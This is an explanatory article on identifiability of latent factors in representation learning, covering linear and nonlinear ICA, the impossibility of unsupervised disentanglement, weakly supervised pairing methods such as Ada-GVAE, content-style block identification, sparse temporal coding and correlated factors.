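# Weak supervision and paired observations as routes to identifiable latent factors

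## Why can hidden factors not be recovered from unlabelled data alone?

In representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to reduce complicated data, such as images or text, to a few meaningful quantities. They usually assume that data arise in two steps. First, some hidden quantities, called the latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), take their values. Then a fixed function g, called the mixing function, turns those values into an observation x = g(z).

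For example, a program might draw a single object on a plain background, with three latent factors that vary from one image to the next. These are the object's size, shape and colour. All three are numerical, with shape measured as roundness, from square to disc, and colour as a position on a colour scale. The drawing program is the mixing function. An observer with a million of these images has several thousand pixel values for each, but no record of the size, shape or colour behind it. The observer wants a disentangled representation, in which one coordinate represents size, another shape and another colour.

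Hidden factors can be recovered from data only if the model is identifiable. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Under this model, μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 therefore give the same chance of heads, and neither a better algorithm nor more tosses can distinguish them.

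In practice, researchers accept identifiability up to a specified ambiguity. A model is identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if only the order and scale of the factors remain undetermined, so size might be the third coordinate instead of the first, or be in inches instead of centimetres. With a nonlinear mixing function, the usual target is weaker. Each learned coordinate may be any invertible function of a single factor, so a disc's radius might be recovered as its area. These ambiguities are harmless because each coordinate still represents one factor. If a model is only linearly identifiable, the learned factors are the true ones multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, so every coordinate may mix size, shape and colour.

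### When the mixing is linear

The oldest version of the problem has a matrix for a mixing function, x = Az, and independent factors. Suppose there are just two of them, size and colour, each following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of the original pair depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. So z₁′ and z₂′ are also independent standard normal variables. An image with size 1 and colour 0 has new coordinates (0.71, 0.71), and an image with size 0 and colour 1 has (−0.71, 0.71). Each new coordinate depends equally on both factors.

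A second drawing program could take z₁′ and z₂′ as its inputs, rotate them back, and then draw exactly as the first one does. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies. Even with unlimited images, an observer would have no reason to prefer "size and colour" to "size minus colour and size plus colour". Statisticians have long known this as the factor rotation problem. The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues gives a rough count that makes the failure unsurprising. A normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, but the matrix A has n² unknown entries.

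Independent component analysis (ICA) makes the factors recoverable by assuming that they are not normally distributed (non-Gaussian). Suppose size and colour are instead uniform, with every value in a range equally likely, so that the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, they fill a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be near zero. This dependence shows that the new coordinates are not the original factors. The general result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, under which two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Comon's version of linear ICA, set out in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), therefore allows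 at most one Gaussian factor, and the factors are then identifiable up to permutation and rescaling.

There is also a more constructive way to see it. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts, so one can search for the combination of the data that looks least Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, makes this precise with excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3. It equals 0 for a normal variable, −1.2 for a uniform one and 3 for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. For independent factors of unit variance and weights whose squares sum to 1,

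kurt(w₁z₁ + … + w_dz_d) = w₁⁴ kurt(z₁) + … + w_d⁴ kurt(z_d).

An equal blend of two uniform factors has weights of 1/√2, whose fourth powers are 1/4, so its kurtosis is −0.6, half that of either factor alone. The search for extreme kurtosis therefore ends at an unmixed factor. With Gaussian factors, every combination has zero kurtosis, so the search cannot distinguish the factors from their mixtures. Kurtosis is only a convenient tool here, though. A variable that takes the values −a, 0 and a with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 also has zero kurtosis, but Forré shows that the identifiability theorem still applies to it, because the theorem requires only non-normality.

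### When the mixing is nonlinear

Images depend nonlinearly on the factors that generate them. For example, averaging an image of a small disc with an image of a large one does not produce an image of a medium disc. For realistic data, g therefore has to be a general smooth and invertible function, and the ICA argument no longer holds for such functions.

The classic demonstration goes back to Darmois in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). Take any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other. Define a new variable y as the conditional distribution function of x₂,

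y = P(x₂ falls below its observed value, given x₁).

The variable y is the rank of x₂, from 0 to 1, among all observations with the same x₁. Ranks within each such group are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, so y is independent of x₁. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and x₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between x₁ and x₁ + 1. Then y is x₂ − x₁, which is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁. Replacing x₂ with y loses no information, because x₁ and y together determine x₂.

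So the brightness of one arbitrary pixel passes every test for being an independent factor. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this outcome absurd. There are also infinitely many such "solutions", because x₁ can be replaced by almost any function of x₁ and x₂ before applying the same construction. With more than two variables, the construction handles one variable at a time, conditioning each on those before it, so reordering the variables gives a different answer, as noted in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021).

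Non-Gaussianity cannot make the factors identifiable in the nonlinear case as it did in the linear one, because a nonlinear function of a single variable can give that variable any distribution. The variable's own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform, and the inverse distribution function of the target then gives it the target distribution. Knowing the exact distributions of size, shape and colour would therefore not be enough to recover these factors, since false factors can be built with the same distributions.

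Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied these older results to disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If z is a vector of two or more independent factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere.

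The proof is short and constructive:

1. Apply to each factor its own cumulative distribution function. The result is a set of independent uniform variables.
2. Apply the inverse distribution function of the standard normal to each. Now they are independent standard normals.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The variables remain independent standard normals, for the reason already given, but each is now a blend of all the others.
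4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution of each factor.

Zhang and Chan (2008) had already used the same trick of making variables Gaussian and rotating them, in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. The new result in 2018 was a proof that the resulting factors can be completely entangled with the original ones, so that each resulting factor depends on every original factor.

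For example, suppose size and colour are uniform between 0 and 1, and an image has size 0.50 and colour 0.84. Step 2 gives normal scores of 0 and 1. A 45-degree rotation turns these into −0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to (0.24, 0.76). If only the colour changes, to 0.50, both scores are 0, the rotation leaves them at 0, and the new coordinates are (0.50, 0.50). Changing one true factor has changed both false factors.

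Suppose a researcher's algorithm returns size, shape and colour, perfectly separated. A second drawing program, whose three inputs are the coordinates of f(z), would have produced the same images with the same frequencies. Relative to that program's inputs, the algorithm's output is entangled. An algorithm that has only the images cannot determine which program drew them, so it cannot be right in both cases.

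The judgement that nobody would write the second program may well be right, but it comes from outside the data. Locatello and colleagues call such outside preferences inductive biases, and they conclude that success requires them in both the learning method and the data. The method has to favour some solutions over others, and the data have to be of a kind for which that preference is correct. They do not claim that disentanglement is impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Their theorem covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

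### The 2018 experiment

The same paper reports a large test of six methods then in use. All were versions of the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network compresses an image into a few numbers with some random noise, and the other rebuilds the image from them. Each method added its own penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues trained every method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven sets of simple images. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in all, with six measures of disentanglement.

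The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remainder came from the random seed, which sets things like a network's starting weights and contains no information about the factors. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

This would have mattered less if researchers could have identified the successful runs without labels. The team tested quantities that need no labels, such as the error of the rebuilt images, but found none that reliably tracked disentanglement. They also tried reusing good settings on other data sets. When they chose the settings using a random data set and measure, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure with a new seed.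 This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the measure changed as well.

Wide variation between seeds is expected if many different solutions fit the images equally well, but it does not prove that they do, because erratic training could also cause it. A different range of penalty strengths might also have improved the results of some methods. As was typical at the time, the experiment used small networks and toy-like images. The measures were also a weakness, as an extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that they do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

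The finding that has held up best is that disentanglement needed very little supervision. In the doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that even imprecise labels for 0.01–0.5% of the images were enough to train disentangled models and to recognise them on the seven data sets.

### Restricting the mixing function

The impossibility results allow the mixing function g to be almost anything, so one way to avoid them is to restrict g. Hyvärinen and Pajunen already did this in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, where they proved that for two factors and a conformal (angle-preserving) g, the solution is unique up to a rotation under some further assumptions. Others assumed a linear mixture followed by a separate distortion of each observed variable. Zhang and Chan imposed a weaker restriction. They preferred the solution whose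 mixing function is closest to a linear map, among all solutions with independent outputs. This preference is sensible for mildly distorted signals, but there is little reason to apply it to images.

A more recent proposal, by Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, relies on sparsity. It assumes that each factor influences only some of the observed variables. More exactly, for every factor there must be a set of observed variables whose only common influence is that factor. The learner then looks for the mixing function that fits the data with the fewest connections. A false solution that blends factors would generally need more connections than the true one, so the learner would reject it. Under these and some milder conditions, Zheng and colleagues proved that the factors are identifiable up to permutation and an invertible function of each. In the linear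 case, sparsity resolves the rotational ambiguity even when the factors are Gaussian.

The drawn images show how hard the condition can be to meet. Size affects a pixel only if the object covers that pixel in some images and not in others, and colour sets the pixel's value whenever the object covers it. If colour changes every number stored for a pixel, then it influences every pixel that size affects, so no set of pixels isolates size. The main nonlinear theorem also needs the same number of observed variables as factors, but these images have thousands of pixels and only three factors. Zheng and colleagues are more hopeful, and take their results on image data as a sign that such conditions may hold in a number of practical cases.

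The alternative is to leave g unrestricted and collect more information: pairs of observations that share some factors, an auxiliary variable such as time or a class label, or data gathered under interventions.

### Measuring recovery

To test these approaches, researchers generate data from known factors and compare the learned coordinates with them. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, they correlate every true factor with every learned coordinate, take absolute values, match factors to coordinates one-to-one so that the sum of the matched values is as large as possible, and average those values. Suppose the correlations are as follows.

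| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | −0.95 |
| Colour | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Matching size with coordinate 2 and colour with coordinate 1 gives (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90. The other matching gives 0.15, so the MCC is 0.90. A perfect score is 1. Changing the order or sign of the coordinates does not affect the MCC.

A middling MCC is hard to interpret without knowing the number of factors. After the 45-degree rotation of two normal factors, each learned coordinate has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor, up to sign. The MCC is therefore 0.71, even though no rotation of two factors can mix them more thoroughly. With four factors, an even blend can lower the MCC to 0.50. Ordinary correlation also lowers the score when a coordinate is a curved function of a single factor, although such a coordinate is consistent with nonlinear identifiability. Using rank correlation avoids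 this problem. The MCC can be computed only when the true factors are known.

### Units that mix concepts

In a neural network, the learned coordinates are the activations of its neurons, which are the numbers the neurons produce for a given input. People who study the insides of language models usually say "concepts" where ICA researchers say "factors". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adds a causal condition to the definition of polysemantic: changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour with respect to each concept.

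Non-identifiability is one way polysemantic neurons can arise. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for size and one for colour. Rotating their activations by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts. If the next layer begins by reversing the rotation, the network's output is the same for every image, so training on outputs alone gives no reason to prefer the unrotated version. The argument applies most directly to the residual stream, the running sum that the layers of a language model read from and add to, because no operation there singles out the individual axes. Inside the blocks that process each word position separately, a nonlinear function acts on one neuron at a time. As Barez and colleagues explain, this breaks the symmetry and gives the individual axes some significance, though it does not guarantee one concept per neuron.

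Superposition is another way that a single neuron can come to respond to several concepts. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. The first concept then produces the activations (1, 0), the second (−0.50, 0.87) and the third (−0.50, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the pair of activations identifies it, but the first neuron has a nonzero activation for all three concepts and the second neuron for two.

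Superposition and rotation are easy to confuse because both produce polysemantic neurons. In superposition there are too few neurons, so even a complete set of labels for all three concepts would not make it possible to give each concept its own neuron when there are only two. The rotated layer has enough neurons, but we lack information about which axes are the right ones. Finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to identify the cause. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the concepts do not outnumber the neurons.

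The distinction matters for the most common remedy, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. The additional units address the shortage. The requirement that only a few be active is an inductive bias in the sense of Locatello and colleagues. It picks out the model's concepts only if those concepts occur sparsely and no other set of directions could reproduce that pattern equally well.

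## How do pairs that share some factors identify them?

Suppose the observer now receives the drawn images in pairs. In one pair, the two objects have the same size and shape but different colours, though nobody has recorded these values. With single images, "size minus colour" and "size plus colour" were as good a choice of factors as size and colour. Within this pair, both blends change but size does not, so a coordinate that stays fixed could represent size but neither blend.

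Pairs that share some factors are often easy to collect. Neighbouring frames of a video share most of their content, and a cropped copy of an animal photograph still shows the same animal. How much the pairs identify depends on what other information the learning algorithm has. In the best case, it has a list of the factors each pair shares.

### When the shared factors are known

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of weak supervision. Restricted labelling supplies the values of some factors for every image. Match pairing supplies two images and the names of the factors they share, without the values. Rank pairing supplies two unrelated images and a label for which has the larger value of one factor. The last two are often easier for people to provide. A person can see which of two objects is bigger without measuring them,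 or find photographs of different people in the same glasses without first defining styles of glasses.

In each case, the algorithm fits a generator, a function from learned coordinates to images, until its output has the same distribution as the data. For pairs that share size, the generator draws the size coordinate once and the other coordinates twice, and the resulting pairs must be distributed like the real ones. Shu and colleagues asked what a perfect fit guarantees. To answer this, they split disentanglement into two properties:

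- A coordinate is *consistent* with size if holding it fixed also holds size fixed, whatever the other coordinates do.
- A coordinate is *restricted* to size if changing it alone changes nothing except size.

More formally, let r and r′ be two independent draws of the remaining coordinates, given the value of the first coordinate ẑ₁. Then ẑ₁ is consistent with size if

E[(size in g(ẑ₁, r) − size in g(ẑ₁, r′))²] = 0.

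Restrictiveness instead requires every factor other than size to stay the same when ẑ₁ is redrawn and the other coordinates are held fixed. A coordinate disentangles size if it has both properties. The definitions redraw coordinates from their conditional distribution, so they also apply when the factors are correlated.

A coordinate can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model's first coordinate is size and its second is colour plus size. The first is consistent with size, because holding it fixed holds size fixed. But it is not restricted to size, because raising it by 1 with the second held fixed raises size by 1 and lowers colour by 1. The second is restricted to colour, because changing it alone changes only colour, but it is not consistent with colour, because holding it fixed does not hold colour fixed.

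Shu and colleagues proved that a perfect fit to any of the three kinds of supervision makes the supervised coordinates consistent. A perfect fit does not make them restricted, however. The model in the example exactly reproduces pairs that share size by drawing its first coordinate once and its second coordinate twice, and it would fit a full set of size labels just as well. So even complete labels for one factor do not guarantee a coordinate that changes only that factor.

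Combining several kinds of pairs can close the gap, and Shu and colleagues give rules for determining when it does. A set of coordinates is consistent exactly when the remaining coordinates, taken together, are restricted to the remaining factors. If two sets are consistent, so are their union and intersection, and the same holds for restricted sets. If each coordinate on its own is consistent, or each is restricted, the model is fully disentangled.

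The intersection rule does the most work. Let the three coordinates be meant for size, shape and colour, in that order, and suppose there are two collections of pairs:

1. The first collection shares size and shape. This makes the first two coordinates jointly consistent, so the shape of a generated object cannot depend on the third coordinate.
2. The second collection shares shape and colour. This makes the last two coordinates jointly consistent, so shape cannot depend on the first coordinate.

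Shape therefore depends on the second coordinate alone, even though no pair was chosen to share only shape. But the second coordinate may still affect other factors. For example, the first coordinate could be size plus shape and still fit both collections, in which case changing the second coordinate alone would change both shape and size. A third collection, whose pairs share size and colour, rules this out because size plus shape changes within those pairs. With all three collections, every coordinate is restricted and the model is fully disentangled.

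The intersection rule also needs the data to be connected, meaning that one can get between any two combinations of size and colour that occur by changing size alone or colour alone at each step, passing only through combinations that occur. Suppose the only objects are small red ones and large blue ones. The second coordinate could then be roundness for the small red objects and minus roundness for the large blue ones. No pair in the first two collections would rule this out, since two objects that share size or colour always belong to the same group.

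Shu and colleagues tested the theory on five sets of simple images, using generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They scored consistency by comparing how much a coordinate varies within pairs that share a factor with how much it varies within random pairs. If the average squared difference is 0.1 for pairs that share the factor and 2.0 for random pairs, the score is 1 − 0.1/2.0 = 0.95. Computing this score requires pairs but not the factors' values. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of one object in a room, supervising a factor gave the expected property for that factor. Five of six tests of the intersection rule agreed with the theory. The team traced the exception to networks that had failed to match the distribution of the pairs.

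Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, even though neither implies the other and each model's supervision targeted only one of them. The correlation must come from the networks' inductive biases. Shu and colleagues think it led earlier researchers to believe, wrongly, that labels for a factor were enough to disentangle it. The correlation is useful when it holds, but the supervision does not guarantee it.

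### When only the number of changed factors is known

We often don't know which factors a pair shares. For example, between two frames from a camera pointed at a robot arm, some joints have moved and the lighting may have changed, but there is no record of which factors changed. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that knowing how many factors changed can be enough to identify the factors.

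In their model there are d factors, of which k change in each pair. The first image comes from z in the usual way, x₁ = g(z). A random draw then picks the shared set S, which contains d − k factors. The second image keeps the values of the factors in S and takes fresh values for the other k. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The factors are independent and continuous.
2. The mixing function g is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
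3. The same number k of factors changes in every pair, and the algorithm has the correct k.
4. If S and S′ are the shared sets of two independently drawn pairs, then P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0 for every factor i.

Any model of this form that exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors up to permutation and an invertible function of each. The 2018 impossibility theorem does not rule this out because it applies to single images.

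The core of the proof concerns pairs that share a particular set of factors S. A model that fits the data must have d − k coordinates that agree within every such pair. If one of these coordinates depended on a factor outside S, it would differ in some pairs, so all of them are functions of the factors in S alone. If a coordinate also agrees within every pair that shares a second set S′, it can depend only on factors in both S and S′. When the two sets have a single factor in common, the coordinate is a function of that factor.

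The intersection rule also applies when the algorithm isn't told which factors each pair shares. The algorithm can still group the pairs by the factors they share, because the same d − k coordinates cannot represent two different shared sets. If they did, they would depend only on the factors in both sets. There are fewer than d − k of those, and an invertible model cannot get d − k independent coordinates from fewer factors.

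The fourth assumption determines which collections of pairs are sufficient. Suppose there are three factors, size, shape and colour, and exactly one, chosen with equal probability, changes in each pair. The shared set is then {size, shape}, {size, colour} or {shape, colour}, each with probability 1/3. Two pairs with shared sets S and S′ isolate size if one set is {size, shape} and the other is {size, colour}. This can happen in two orders, each with probability 1/9, so P(S ∩ S′ = {size}) = 2/9. The probability is the same for shape and colour, so the assumption is satisfied.

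With position as a fourth factor, factors might change only in fixed couples, either size with shape or colour with position. Any two shared sets would then either match exactly or have nothing in common, so no factor would ever be isolated. Rotating size and shape by 45 degrees, as in the Gaussian example, would produce two blends that both stay fixed when size and shape do and both change when they change. No number of such pairs would be enough to detect the rotation. The pairs would identify only a size-and-shape block and a colour-and-position block. If all six couples were equally likely to change, the probability that two shared sets isolate any given factor would be 6/36, and the condition would hold.

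As written, the condition also excludes some cases of sparse change that the proof's logic should cover. Two sets of d − k shared factors always have at least d − 2k in common, so they can overlap in a single factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2. With four factors of which one changes, any two shared sets overlap in at least two factors. But the same argument can use more than two sets. The sets {size, shape, colour}, {size, shape, position} and {size, colour, position} have only size in common, so a coordinate that agrees in all three kinds of pair is a function of size.

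*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) invokes the theorem for pairs of trajectories that share all d factors and differ only in their starting conditions. These pairs can separate the factors from the starting conditions. If there are two or more factors, though, the pairs cannot separate them from each other, because the shared set always contains every factor, never one alone, and any blend of the factors is shared too.

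### An algorithm for unknown changes

The theorem concerns exact fits to unlimited data. For practical use, Locatello and colleagues designed the Ada-GVAE (adaptive group variational autoencoder), which does not even need k. Its compressing network, the encoder, gives each coordinate a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image. Training on a pair goes as follows:

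1. Encode both images.
2. For each coordinate i, compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence δᵢ between the two distributions. This is a measure of how different they are, and it is zero if they are identical.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence, τ = (max δᵢ + min δᵢ)/2. Treat the coordinates below it as shared.
4. For each shared coordinate, average the two means and the two variances, and use the result for both images. Leave the other coordinates alone.
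5. Decode both images and update the networks. The objective rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises distributions that stray from a standard normal, with a weight β on the penalty.

For example, suppose every distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the three means are (0.50, 1.20, −0.30) for the first image and (0.52, 0.40, −0.33) for the second. With equal variances, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. The three divergences are 0.02, 32 and 0.045, so the threshold is about 16. The algorithm treats the first and third coordinates as shared and replaces their means by 0.51 and −0.315 in both images.

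Averaging encourages disentanglement. After step 4, the decoder has only one value per shared coordinate, so everything that differs between the images has to pass through the unshared ones. If the encoder spread colour over two coordinates and the algorithm averaged one of them, both rebuilt images would be slightly the wrong colour. Encoding colour in a single coordinate avoids this error.

The threshold is a rule of thumb that assumes at least one factor stayed the same. Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the correct k if the encoder is already disentangled, but this is true only if the changes are of similar size. If colour changes with a divergence of 32, size changes with a divergence of 10, and shape does not change, the threshold is 16, so the algorithm wrongly averages size. With equal variances, this happens to any change less than about 71% as large as the largest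 one.

They tested the approach on five data sets with known factors, including photographs of a real robot arm (MPI3D). To make a pair, they took one image's factors and resampled either a fixed number of them or a number that varied at random from pair to pair. They trained 6,000 weakly supervised models and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models of the six types in the 2018 experiment. Half of the weakly supervised models used the adaptive methods, and half used older methods that require specifying which factors a pair shares. With a random number of changes, the adaptive models were clearly more disentangled than the unsupervised ones. They remained competitive when labels were used to choose the best run for the unsupervised models but not for the adaptive ones.

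Unlike in the 2018 experiment, reconstruction error could be used to pick out the good runs without labels. Models with a low error also tended to be more useful for later tasks. In one test, the team trained classifiers on images in which one factor never varied, such as images of only red objects, and then tested them on images in which that factor took other values. Accuracy fell but stayed well above that of guessing from class frequencies.

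The Ada-GVAE did better when fewer factors changed, because it could average more coordinates and so got more constraints from each pair. When exactly one factor changed and the algorithm was given its name, the older group-based method, GVAE, generally did better than the adaptive one. In another test, where several factors could change but GVAE was given the name of only one, its performance fell, most of all on the data sets with more factors. If the label names colour but size has changed too, GVAE averages the size coordinate, so the model can represent the difference in size only through the colour coordinate, which then mixes the two factors.

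All this evidence comes from pairs that researchers built from complete tables of factor values, so the changes closely followed the assumed model. The factors in these data sets are also discrete, though the theorem requires continuous ones.

### When every pair shares the same factors

A popular way to train image networks uses artificial pairs. The researcher makes two altered copies of a photograph by cropping it, shifting its colours or blurring it, and trains an encoder to give both copies similar outputs. These alterations, called augmentations, are meant to preserve the important properties, so the same factors are shared in every pair.

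von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such pairs identify. They divide the factors into content c, which never changes within a pair, and style s, which may. The two views are x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃). The factors may depend on each other in any way, and content may influence style. For example, the species of an animal may influence its colour.

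The content is then *block-identifiable*, meaning that the learned content ĉ equals h(c) for some invertible function h. It therefore contains all the information about content and none of the additional information in style. The theorem requires a smooth invertible mixing function, a density that is positive almost everywhere, and the correct number of content factors. Every style factor must also have some chance of changing, alone or with others, and small changes in every direction must be possible.

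In the version closest to practice, the encoder minimises

E‖ĉ(x) − ĉ(x̃)‖² − H(ĉ(x)).

The first term penalises differences between the encoder's outputs for the two views. An encoder could make this term zero by giving every image the same output, so the second term rewards high entropy H, a measure of how widely the outputs spread out. Any dependence on style raises the first term, because style sometimes changes between views, and dropping some of the content lowers the entropy. The best encoder therefore keeps all of the content and nothing else. SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind, approximately optimises the same quantity by pulling the two views of an image together and pushing different images apart.

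This gives a block and not single factors because every function of the shared factors is also shared. If size and shape are both content, for example, then size plus shape and size minus shape are also identical in the two views. The shared set never varies in a way that separates size from shape, so the fourth assumption of the 2020 theorem fails for them. More crops of more photographs cannot help. Separating size from shape would take some pairs in which one changes and the other does not.

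The theory held up well in simulations with five content and five style factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used a flexible regression to predict the true factors from the learned content, and measured the fraction of variance explained (R²). For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings. For style, it was 0.07 when all factors were independent, but 0.80 when style factors depended on one another and on content. The 0.80 is consistent with the theorem, because when style depends on content, knowing the content is enough to predict much of the style.

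Realistic augmentations worked less well than direct changes to the underlying factors in an experiment on rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. The kind of object ought to be content under any augmentation. When the second image in each pair was rendered after changing the factors directly, a linear classifier recovered the kind of object perfectly, with a score of 1.00. The score was 0.42 with colour distortion of the finished image, 0.28 with large crops, and 0.97 with both. Image edits don't correspond neatly to changes in a few factors, since rotating the picture alters both the position and the rotation of the object, and colour distortion produces colour combinations that never occur in the original images. Each edit can also leave some incidental property unchanged, which the encoder can then use in place of the kind of object.

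The number of learned coordinates also affects what the encoder learns. With fewer coordinates than content factors, the encoder learned a mixture of the content. With more, it encoded style in the spare coordinates, because this increased the entropy.

### When most changes are small

In video, a factor rarely stays exactly the same between frames. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured more than 300,000 transitions of object outlines in YouTube and driving videos. Most changes in horizontal position, vertical position and size were tiny and a few were large, so each distribution had a sharp peak and heavy tails.

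Their model turns this into an assumption. The factors in one frame are independent standard normals, and each factor then changes independently, with a density proportional to

exp(−λ|change|^α), α < 2.

The number λ sets the typical size of a change. The exponent α sets the shape of the distribution: α = 2 gives the normal distribution, α = 1 gives the Laplace distribution, and smaller values give sparser changes. An α of about 0.5 fitted the videos best. If a learned model has the same α and λ as the true one and matches the distribution of neighbouring frames, it recovers the factors up to permutation and sign flips. This result is stronger than the earlier ones, which allow any invertible function of each factor, because the model also specifies the exact distribution of the factors.

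Rotating independent standard normals leaves their distribution unchanged, so single frames cannot rule out a rotation, but the changes between frames can. Suppose an object moves one unit to the right. In the true coordinates the change is (1, 0), and after a 45-degree rotation it is (0.71, 0.71). With α = 1, the sum of |change|^α is 1 in the true coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones, so a rotated model would give this movement too low a probability. With α = 2, the sums are 1 and 0.50 + 0.50 = 1, so the two models are indistinguishable. As in linear ICA, identification comes from non-Gaussianity, but here the changes are non-Gaussian rather than the factors.

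Klindt and colleagues trained SlowVAE, a variational autoencoder whose prior favours small changes in each coordinate from one frame to the next, with α = 1 for mathematical convenience. It needs no threshold and no count of changed factors. They report that it often outperformed the best existing methods, both on established benchmarks and on two new ones with realistic motion. They also point out that real videos violate the theorem's assumption that factors change independently. For example, a car driving towards the camera changes its position and apparent size at once.

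### Correlated factors

Dependence between factors is also a problem outside video. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, and a data set of people will contain few exceptions. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that such dependence favours entangled solutions in standard methods, which assume independent coordinates. They proved that if the true factors are dependent and the model's coordinates are independent, only an entangled model can reach the best possible fit. A disentangled model with independent coordinates would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as if height and foot length were unrelated, so it would fit badly to data that contain almost no such people.

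They then trained 4,260 models on image sets in which they had correlated one pair of factors. In Shapes3D, for example, they correlated an object's size with the horizontal angle of view. A parameter σ set the scatter around a straight line, so a smaller σ meant a stronger correlation. For the models trained without supervision, they scored how hard it was to separate the two factors, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

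| Correlation in Shapes3D | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the strongly correlated case, one learned coordinate typically followed the line along which size and angle rise together (again "size plus angle"), and another followed the direction across it ("size minus angle"). The effect was in the same direction but smaller in the other data sets; for the robot arm, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.20. The problem did not show up in most standard measures of disentanglement, partly because they average over all the factors and only two were affected.

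Training on pairs largely removed the entanglement caused by correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues trained the Ada-GVAE on pairs in which exactly one factor changed, but they kept the correlation in the data. When size changed, its new value still had to be plausible for the angle, so under strong correlation the change was usually very small. Even so, the models were far less entangled at every strength of correlation, and many reached a perfect score on a standard measure. A likely reason is that the direction of a change matters more than its magnitude. Even a small change in size alters both "size plus angle" and "size minus angle", so a model that averages either of them across the pair loses some of the difference between the images.

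The 2020 theorem assumes independent factors, so it does not cover this case. But the result on content and style shows that the argument about what stays fixed within a pair does not rely on independence. The experimental support is limited despite the 4,260 models, because the tests with pairs used only variants of Shapes3D and only one factor changed within each pair.

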